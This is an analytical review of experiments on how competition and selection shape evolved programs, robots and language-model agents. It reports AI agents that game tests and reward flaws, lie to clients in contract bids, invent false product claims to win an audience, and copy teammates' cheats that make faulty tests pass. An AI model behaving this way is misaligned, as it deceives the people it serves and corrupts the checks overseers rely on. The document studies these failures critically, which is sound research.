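By deleting the organisms that looked fast, the test gave an advantage to any that were fast but looked slow. Hiding the test from the organisms was not enough to prevent this, because some still got through by behaving at random.

In many of the other cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, the candidates never meet and compete only for a researcher's score. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, copies the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, because the tests counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

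One case did involve direct competition. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved program won many games by immediately making a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their internal representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which the tournament rules counted as a win for the evolved program.

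Researchers usually dealt with such exploits by correcting the score or closing the loophole, but this did not always work. One team used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got a result with every atom at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model corrected it, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

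### Robots that gave misleading signals

Signals can help a group find food, but they also give each member a way to mislead the others. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved controllers for small robots that searched an arena for food (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007). The food and a source of poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close up. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison.

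Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see. Emitting light carried no direct penalty, but only eight of the ten robots in a colony could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place. The researchers simulated 100 colonies for 500 generations, and later confirmed that the evolved controllers produced the same behaviour in physical robots.

Researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best individual robots or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

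| | Best robots selected | Best colonies selected |
|---|---|---|
| **Colonies of clones** | Useful signals | Useful signals |
| **Colonies of unrelated robots** | Misleading signals | Useful signals |

In three of the four combinations, robots performed better when they could signal. Where the researchers selected whole colonies of clones, robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling food worked better, with an average score of about 260, against 197 for signalling poison. But once one of these codes was well established, no run switched to the other, because changing either the signal or the response to it would have disrupted communication.

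When unrelated robots were selected individually, colonies that could signal with blue light performed worse than colonies without lights. In all 20 runs the robots tended to light up far from the food, but in 17 of them robots were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction arose in the early generations, when robots flashed at random. More robots gathered at the food than elsewhere, so more blue light came from there, and following it helped robots find food. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then draw competitors away.

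A follow-up paper, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), examined this last combination more closely by measuring how well blue light predicted the direction of the food. Its predictive value peaked at generation 16, then fell steeply as robots near the food stopped lighting up. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, although 11.2% did so more than half the time.

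The light never became completely uninformative. As it became a less reliable sign of food, robots followed it less, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. Selection against honest signals therefore weakened as they became rarer, leaving a mixture of behaviours.

Later experiments on helping gave a similar result. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an arena with small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that needed at least two. A robot earned one point for delivering a small token, while delivering a large one earned a point for each of the ten robots in the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that robots evolved to cooperate when only large tokens were available. When both kinds were available, related robots cooperated on the large tokens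 and unrelated robots pushed the small ones.

In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots foraged in pairs. Clones evolved to help each other often. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, helping stayed very low, and by the end the best robots helped less often than they would have by chance. These runs do not test reciprocity, because the robots had no memory.

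### Programs that paid one another

From the 1970s, the computer scientist John Holland developed classifier systems, in which many simple rules compete to act on a problem. When a solution takes many moves by different agents and the reward comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which agents earned it. The robots' token-pushing did not raise this difficulty.

Holland designed a kind of market called the bucket brigade. As *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, agents bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the winners of the previous step. Suppose agent A pays 20 to make the first move, B pays A 50 to make the second, and C pays B 80 to make the last, which earns a reward of 100. A and B each make a profit of 30 and C makes 20, so the agents that acted before the reward arrived also share in it.

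This works only if the accounts balance. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* points out that Holland's system allowed money to appear from nothing. If C paid 80 and the system credited the full 80 to each of two earlier agents, it would create 80 units. Agents could then grow rich by trading with one another without solving the problem, and use that wealth to outbid agents that did useful work.

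The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber closed this loophole by requiring that money be conserved, so every unit an agent receives comes from another agent or from a reward for the system's performance. In the example, the three profits add up to 80, which is the reward of 100 minus the 20 that A paid to start. The agents as a group cannot gain more than the reward, and an agent that contributes nothing can profit only if another agent overpays.

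Eric Baum, another computer scientist, added strict property rights in a system called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. The winner of each auction buys the whole problem in its current state and owns it until the next winner buys it. An agent that leaves the problem in a worse state can expect to sell it for less. Property rights prevent an agent from profiting by actions that do not help the system as a whole. Without them, an agent might collect a share of a reward it did nothing to earn, or spoil other agents' work without losing anything.

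Both rules are needed because conserving money does not stop an agent from taking what another agent earned, and property rights do not help if the money is worthless.

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum (1996) argues that prices in such a market come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. A new agent can enter only if it is expected to do better than its direct competitors, and the system removes agents that go broke. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) started with random code and evolved an economy that solved almost all its block-stacking problems, with goal stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods managed stacks of at most eight. The methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not show how much either rule contributed to the success.

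The agents in the Hayek machine could stay as selfish and compete as intensely as before, but honest accounting made useful work the way to get rich. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version that uses Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that the market has an equilibrium in which the system makes the best possible decisions overall. More recently, *Economy of Minds* extended Baum's design to language-model agents.

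These guarantees concern the reward the designer chose. If that reward favours something harmful, a well-run economy of agents will pursue it efficiently. Applying such rules to agents that deal with the public also creates enforcement problems.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps (Baker et al., *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' scores were the reverse. The agents learned by self-play and received no direct reward for using the objects.

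The hiders first learned to run away, then to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Each advance by one team gave the other a new problem to solve, so the agents learned to use tools by competing, without anyone designing lessons for them. The hiders also divided the work of building shelters among themselves. Since teammates shared every point, they had no reason to exploit each other.

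The same pressure led agents to exploit flaws in the simulator. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to look into the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the floor. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before the seekers could use them. In other versions, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena through its walls, and seekers used a ramp against a wall to launch themselves into the air.

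Riding a box and building a shelter both earned the agents points. Only the researchers' expectations made one an exploit and the other a skill, because the reward did not distinguish between them. Riding boxes harmed nobody outside the game, but an agent trained the same way for a real task could carry such habits into settings where they do harm.

### How much does the record prove?

These experiments show that competition can produce deception and parasitism in very simple agents, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it does. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". Nobody knows how many uneventful experiments there were. Some details are also second-hand. For example, a story that some robots lit up after finding food but hid the light by driving behind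 the food source comes from a personal communication.

Although the collection overstates how dramatic exploits are, ordinary research papers probably understate how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers often treat exploits as nuisances, fix them and report only the final successful experiment. They propose surveying researchers, which could give a better estimate but would still depend on what people remember.

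The signalling experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers fixed the conditions in advance and ran each one 20 times. Misleading signals evolved in one of the four combinations, but the researchers chose those combinations, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of competing systems will become deceptive. The contrast between the combinations is more informative, because the robots, lights and food were the same in all four, and changing either who shared a colony or what the researchers selected was enough to replace misleading signals with useful ones.

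Cooperation can also survive for reasons that have little to do with its rewards. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in Aevol, another digital evolution system, in which organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. Researchers let this behaviour evolve while it reduced an organism's fitness only slightly, then increased the penalty. Most populations soon stopped cooperating, but some continued even when the researchers reran the higher-penalty stage many times. In these populations, the genes for cooperation often overlapped with genes the organism needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually have damaged the other.

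## How does competitive selection change language-model agents?

The parasites in Tierra and the robots with blue lights could not plan, so their tricks came from selection alone. Agents built on language models can reason about what will win and can learn a trick by reading about it. Traits can also pass between them in more ways: through the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), instructions an agent writes for itself, or work that other agents see. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 each tested one of these routes.

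### A market that charges by the token

Pilgrim and colleagues built an arithmetic market in which mutated copies of profitable agents replaced bankrupt ones. Accuracy rose to 94% when agents paid fines for wrong answers and fell to 10% when they paid for tokens.

The payment rules explain the direction of both changes. In the first market, an agent with accuracy *a* earns 100 − 500(1 − *a*) per round on average, so it profits only if its accuracy is above 80%. In the second, an agent profits only if it writes fewer than 100 tokens. Answers in the last round averaged 160 tokens, so there was still pressure towards shorter answers when the experiment stopped.

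The rewriting model might also tend to add detail every time, so prompts would drift in that direction even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this drift with a neutral condition, in which they removed and copied agents at random. They replaced two agents each round, at least matching the average turnover in the markets (0.74 with fines and 1.99 with token charges). They ran each condition ten times, with the same arithmetic problems in all three.

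| Average over ten runs | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy in the last round** | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| **Tokens per answer in the last round** | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| **Share of final agents descended from the most successful founder** | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Both markets ended up differing significantly in accuracy from the neutral populations, and the token market also ended with significantly shorter answers. The difference between 443 and 383 tokens could be chance, so selection may not have caused the longer answers in the market with fines. The neutral populations drifted towards longer and more accurate answers, so selection in the token market seems to have worked against the drift.

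Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though agents gained nothing from wrong answers, because accuracy is tied to response length. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Biologists call characteristics that change together because of such a link correlated traits. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so the link comes from the model, not the market.

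A payment rule can therefore change behaviour that it does not cover. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which the link between traits was known, but an operator may not know which traits are linked. They cite models that behaved badly in unrelated ways after other researchers trained them to write insecure code.

No agent could have planned the collapse, because neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts had any information about the charge for tokens. The rewrites produced many variations, including lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and the agents whose prompts contained such a line stayed solvent. In eight of the ten runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder.

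The experiment does not show how strong selection has to be to change the agents. Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Their two markets also differ in two ways, since only one fines errors and only the other charges for tokens. They did not test a market that does both, which would be closer to what most businesses face. The agents never traded or communicated, so the results do not show whether they would collude on prices.

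### Training on what an audience prefers

In the arithmetic market, the underlying model stayed the same. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, let an audience's choices alter the model's weights. Their models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The audience was 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies. Training had three steps:

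1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or news event.
2. Each member of the audience comments on both and picks one.
3. The researchers train the model on the message that the majority picked, including the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other.

In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each against its untrained self on 1,024 new items per task. Separately, GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

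| Task | Harm measured | Model | Contests won against untrained model | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections** | Disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
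| **Social media** | Disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of the six rows, but the paper's headline figures make the increases look larger than they were. The abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, based on Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, it pairs numbers from different runs. For example, it sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% gain. In Qwen's sales row, success barely changed, and misrepresentation rose by about four pitches in a thousand.

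The audience saw only the messages, which helps explain why inventing details could help a model succeed. Specific details make a pitch more attractive, and an audience that cannot see the original product description cannot penalise false ones. In one example, the description of a watch case did not mention a material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". The models made these errors even though they had instructions to stay truthful.

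El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in elections both rose again. They count populist rhetoric as a harm, although they accept that it can express genuine public sentiment. Election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four runs. The effect on sales pitches therefore looks fairly robust, while the effect on disinformation seems to depend on the audience.

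The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That test did not measure whether people reward deception. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims. They also did not train a model on randomly picked messages for comparison, so some of the harm might come from training a model on its own writing.

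*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a separate bargaining experiment that supports the general finding. Training Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit as a buyer or seller made it a stronger negotiator but a less honest one. Even without this training, models from several companies misled the other side about the prices they would accept, but gained nothing by it. The better-informed side usually got the smaller share, because it opened with softer offers and conceded more. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the two became so aggressive that their combined gains fell.

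### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also revise its own strategy once it learns whether it won, without waiting for an operator to copy a more successful one. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o, which has the bidders' true costs and abilities, counts their false claims.

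After a session, the agent reads the transcript and the result, writes down why it won or lost, and rewrites its instructions. Ying and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures below are the lowest and highest among the six models when the instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| **Contracts won** | 2–10% | 20–48% |
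| **Sessions with at least one false claim** | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| **Turns that contained a false claim** | 36–64% | 48–78% |

After rewriting, every model won more contracts and made false claims in more of its turns. But the agents already lied in at least 84% of sessions beforehand, so rewriting did not introduce the deception. The scenarios made lying likely, since neither website developer can meet both of the client's conditions, the client's instructions favour bidders who promise to meet them, and nobody checks the finished work.

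Some of the jump in contracts won may come from a difference in format or scoring. The "before" figures match the paper's results for single proposals, where the two bidders' win rates add up to 12% at most, even though the client's task was to name one of them the winner. In the longer sessions without rewriting, the two rates add up to 100%.

Ying and colleagues also tried steering the revisions with advice. Agents advised to win without lying still did well, and Gemini won every contract in a smaller test with ten scenarios. But even with this advice, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five false claims per session. When the researchers moved revised agents to nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time if their advice had encouraged deception, while Qwen won 67% of the time with the honest advice. This suggests that deceptive tactics transfer more easily, but it does not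 show that a truthful bidder would lose.

The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and there was no population in which to test whether a few honest bidders could spread.

Unlike the silent calculator, these bidders seem to have known what they were doing, and their deception looks planned. They had the true facts and the client's wishes. After revising their instructions without steering, they identified every statement of their own that the auditor had marked as deceptive. Agents advised to deceive identified only about 70% and described some of the rest as ordinary tactics.

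### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents that work together can also copy each other directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

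When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was empty and agents had nothing to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence. Knowing how to get code accepted was enough to start the cheating, and examples then spread it. In another experiment, one accepted cheat in the file raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

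An example of cheating seems to give agents both permission and a method. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and they copied it most when it was labeled "accepted". Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also spread from rejected submissions, which still show how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

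Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters reached 30% within a few rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not control which agents had a cheating neighbour after the first step, so part of that gap could have another cause, such as some problems being easier to cheat on. The experiments with planted files are stronger evidence because Vaid chose what each agent saw in them.

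Warnings helped most when they came early. In teams whose file had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting. In another study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also cannot show how often a first cheat appears in real teams, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every problem contained a faulty test.

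### Imitation as heredity

Vaid's agents had no offspring, but the cheating still spread through a form of heredity, which in Lewontin's scheme can be cultural. An agent that reads about another agent's cheat and then uses it resembles the agent it copied, much as a child resembles a parent. *Cultural Evolution*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes the same point about people and other animals, and treats imitation, language and teaching as ways of inheriting a trait.

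The other two conditions are also present, since agents submit different solutions and imitate accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The copies need not be exact. In Vaid's first experiment, every cheating agent wrote its own code, so the idea spread rather than the code. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar process in simulated groups, where language-model agents propose rules, learn from one another's results and vote on a rule for the next round. The chosen rule persists without anyone copying the model's parameters.

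Imitation can spread a trait faster than replacement, because no agent has to go bankrupt first. But it can also be a weaker form of heredity than prompts or weights, which last until somebody changes them. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

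| Experiment | What passes on | What selects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilgrim and colleagues** | System prompt | Bankruptcy, then copying from the five most profitable agents | 25 rounds |
| **El and Zou** | Model weights | Majority choice of a simulated audience | One pass through the training data |
| **Ying and colleagues** | Instructions the agent wrote for itself | The agent's own view of why it won or lost | One revision |
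| **Vaid** | Behaviour seen in others' work | Acceptance by an automatic check, and the observer's decision to copy | Up to five rounds |

These differences affect how fast a population can change. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, as the arithmetic agents kept their prompts. In Lamarckian evolution, they pass on what they learn, as the bidders did to their revised versions. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, because under selection alone a population changes only as rare successful types multiply.

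The same model shows what happens if the test rewards the wrong thing. Each generation, one of two actions succeeds, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest when a share *p* of its members choose it. With a share *f* instead, its growth per generation falls short of the best possible by

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

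Suppose the first action succeeds 70% of the time, but the evaluator scores a 50% share as best. Searching moves *f* towards 0.5, where the shortfall is about 0.08, or roughly 8% fewer descendants in each generation. Testing more variants only moves the lineage to 0.5 sooner, and its measured score keeps improving as it does.

Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, because it acts on how many descendants a lineage actually leaves. This is less reassuring for a market, where survival depends on what customers pay for. In the token market, the agents that wrote least survived, so selection caused the problem and more rounds would not have fixed it.

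### How far the chosen incentives explain the results

In each of the four experiments, the researchers set up a situation that rewarded bad behaviour. Wrong answers carried no penalty in the token market, and the simulated audience could not check a sales pitch. The website developers could not truthfully offer what the client wanted, and honest code could not pass Vaid's faulty test. The experiments therefore show how agents respond to such incentives, but not how common those incentives are outside the laboratory.

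Changing the rules can change the result, as the fines for wrong answers did. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online sellers under three financial pressures: higher platform fees, a debt crisis, and a price war. With reputation scores alone, deception was similar under all three. When the market added warrants, a form of guarantee, deception fell almost to zero among sellers facing higher fees or a debt crisis. In a price war, however, sellers deceived buyers about as much as they did without warrants.

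## Which language-model agents win repeated games?

The agents that skimped on arithmetic, embellished sales pitches or lied in bids gained at the expense of people or programs that could not retaliate, but in a repeated game the other side can. Several research teams have had language models play the standard social dilemmas, then simulated copying whichever agents earned most, to see whether the winners cooperate. Their results conflict, largely because they used different-sized groups of agents and worded the instructions differently.

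### Ten generations of the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round the agents paired up, and one agent in each pair could give the other part of what it held. The recipient got double the amount given, so a gift of 5 units added 10 to its total.

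No two agents meet twice, so a donor cannot expect repayment from the recipient. But the donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift gave in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. Cooperation can therefore only rest on reputation, a mechanism Nowak calls indirect reciprocity.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write their own strategies, and join the next game. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents built up cooperation in three runs. GPT-4o agents became poorer over the generations in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved in several runs and then collapsed. By the tenth generation, a randomly chosen Claude strategy opened by giving away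 62% of its holdings, compared with 6% for a GPT-4o strategy.

The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the two failed runs with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations starting below some threshold fall into mutual defection, much as Tit for Tat needs a minimum share of the population to get ahead of defectors, but five runs are too few to locate the threshold. They also let donors spend some of their wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average, while Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up poorer.

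It is unclear how much selection contributed to this difference. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the populations could have drifted apart even if survival had been random. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design cannot rule this out, which is why they added the randomly copied populations to their own market. There is also some sign of selection. In Claude's best run, survivors had given more than the discarded agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run.

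### Strategies written in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar had four newer models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and turn them into code. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The default prompt used the language of game theory. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "refine" prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its default strategies. Each agent was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and it drew one of the 25 matching strategies at random for each 1,000-round match.

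The attitudes then competed in a Moran process, the classic model of selection in a small population. At each step, the process copies one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces another agent chosen at random, so the population stays at 12. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over. Luck matters much more than under the replicator dynamics, because a type with high payoffs can die out before it spreads. If payoffs made no difference, each type would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so aggressive agents would win a third of the runs if they started with four of the 12 places and two thirds if they started with eight.

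The table gives the share of 500 runs in which aggressive agents took over, from the lowest to the highest of the three prompts.

| | 4 of each attitude | 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 8 aggressive, with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2–23% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2–24% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14–27% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2–12% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
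| **If payoffs made no difference** | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance for every model and prompt, even when they started as the majority. In evenly mixed populations, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. With a 10% error rate, aggressive agents beat chance only for the two Gemini models and only under some prompts. They won up to 40% of runs when the population started evenly mixed and up to 77% when they started as the majority.

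Each population contained strategies from a single model, so these figures do not show which company's model would beat another's. They are also weak evidence about companies. With the default prompt and an even mix, aggressive agents won 2% of runs for Claude, GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from the other Google model as much as from Claude and GPT. Each model also coded its own strategies, so what looks like a difference in character could be a difference in coding skill.

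The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. When Claude criticised and rewrote its strategies, aggressive agents took over more often, with takeovers rising from 2% to 23% in even populations and from 12% to 59% where aggressive agents began as the majority. The payoffs suggest that the successful "aggressive" agents were largely cooperating. The rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points a round against each other, while the originals earned 1.00, the payoff for permanent mutual defection. The gap in cooperation rates between Claude's cooperative and aggressive agents also shrank from 56 percentage points to 16.

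### Why larger groups do worse

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also had models write strategies in advance, but found that exploitative strategies usually won. Six models wrote "collective" and "exploitative" strategies for three games with more than two players. A population of 512 simulated users began with an even mix of models and attitudes. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their model and attitude, and the rest copied other users with probability proportional to payoff, with a 10% chance of a random change.

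When users played in groups of 64, an exploitative strategy type had the largest share at the end of all 300 simulations, and in 298 of them that type came from Claude Haiku 4.5. These populations captured only 5% to 20% of the possible gain from cooperating. Populations playing in groups of four captured 20% to 73%. In one game, where players harvest a shared resource that regrows, collective strategies came out ahead in every simulation with groups of four.

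The public goods game, another of the three, shows why group size matters. Each contribution of 1 unit is doubled and split equally among everyone in the group, including the contributor. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 2/4, or 0.50, and loses 0.50. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back 2/64, or about 0.03, and loses 0.97. Retaliation also becomes clumsier, because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also punishes the other 62 members.

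Zúñiga Bolívar notes the tension between the two results but doesn't settle whether population size or the method of copying explains it. Group size seems a better explanation, because Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and results still worsened as the groups grew. Their strategies also had access to the number of rounds, which gives agents a reason to defect near the end.

Willis and colleagues also report that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, but the two groups differ in much more than age. Mistral's strategies hardly changed between "collective" and "exploitative" instructions, so some of its better results may come from failing to follow instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction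 to exploit and defected almost constantly. The finding may therefore reflect newer models' greater ability to follow instructions more than a decline in cooperativeness. This is still a concern, because a user who wants an exploitative agent can get a more effective one from a more capable model.

### A winner that makes everyone poorer

Selection can spread a type of agent that leaves the whole population worse off, as it can with defectors in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. A payoff table from Tirapongprasert and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave one model, Gemma 3 12B, three personas and had each pairing play 15 games of 30 rounds, with the usual payoffs and a 10% chance that an agent's move would flip by mistake.

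- The neutral persona has no motive beyond maximising its own payoff.
- The deceptive persona ("dec") cares more about its own payoff than its opponent's and may consider misleading the opponent.
- The benevolent persona ("ben") cares about both payoffs equally and does not wish to deceive, but "will defend your score" against exploitation.

Each entry below is the average payoff per round of the persona that labels the row.

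| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not label the table to show whether the agents could exchange messages. It fits the games with messages, because benevolent agents tended to take over in those, while neutral agents usually prevailed in games without messages.

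The benevolent persona earns the most in every column. Suppose a share *s* of the population is benevolent and the rest is neutral:

- A neutral agent earns 2.33(1 − *s*) + 1.84*s* = 2.33 − 0.49*s*.
- A benevolent agent earns 2.34(1 − *s*) + 1.90*s* = 2.34 − 0.44*s*.

The benevolent agent earns 0.01 + 0.05*s* more than the neutral agent, where *s* is the benevolent share of the population. This advantage is positive at any share, so under replicator dynamics the benevolent type keeps growing. As it grows, the population's average payoff falls from 2.33 when everyone is neutral to 2.10 at an even split and 1.90 when everyone is benevolent, a loss of 18%. The choice between the two personas is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with benevolence as defection.

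Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only about a third of their moves, even when they could send messages, so their name is misleading. Of the classic strategies, their play was closest to Hard Tit for Tat, which retaliates for three rounds after a defection. With errors in one move out of ten, such agents would spend much of their time punishing accidental defections. At this error rate, two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29, so a benevolent pair is closer to mutual defection. When neutral agents could explain themselves, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%.

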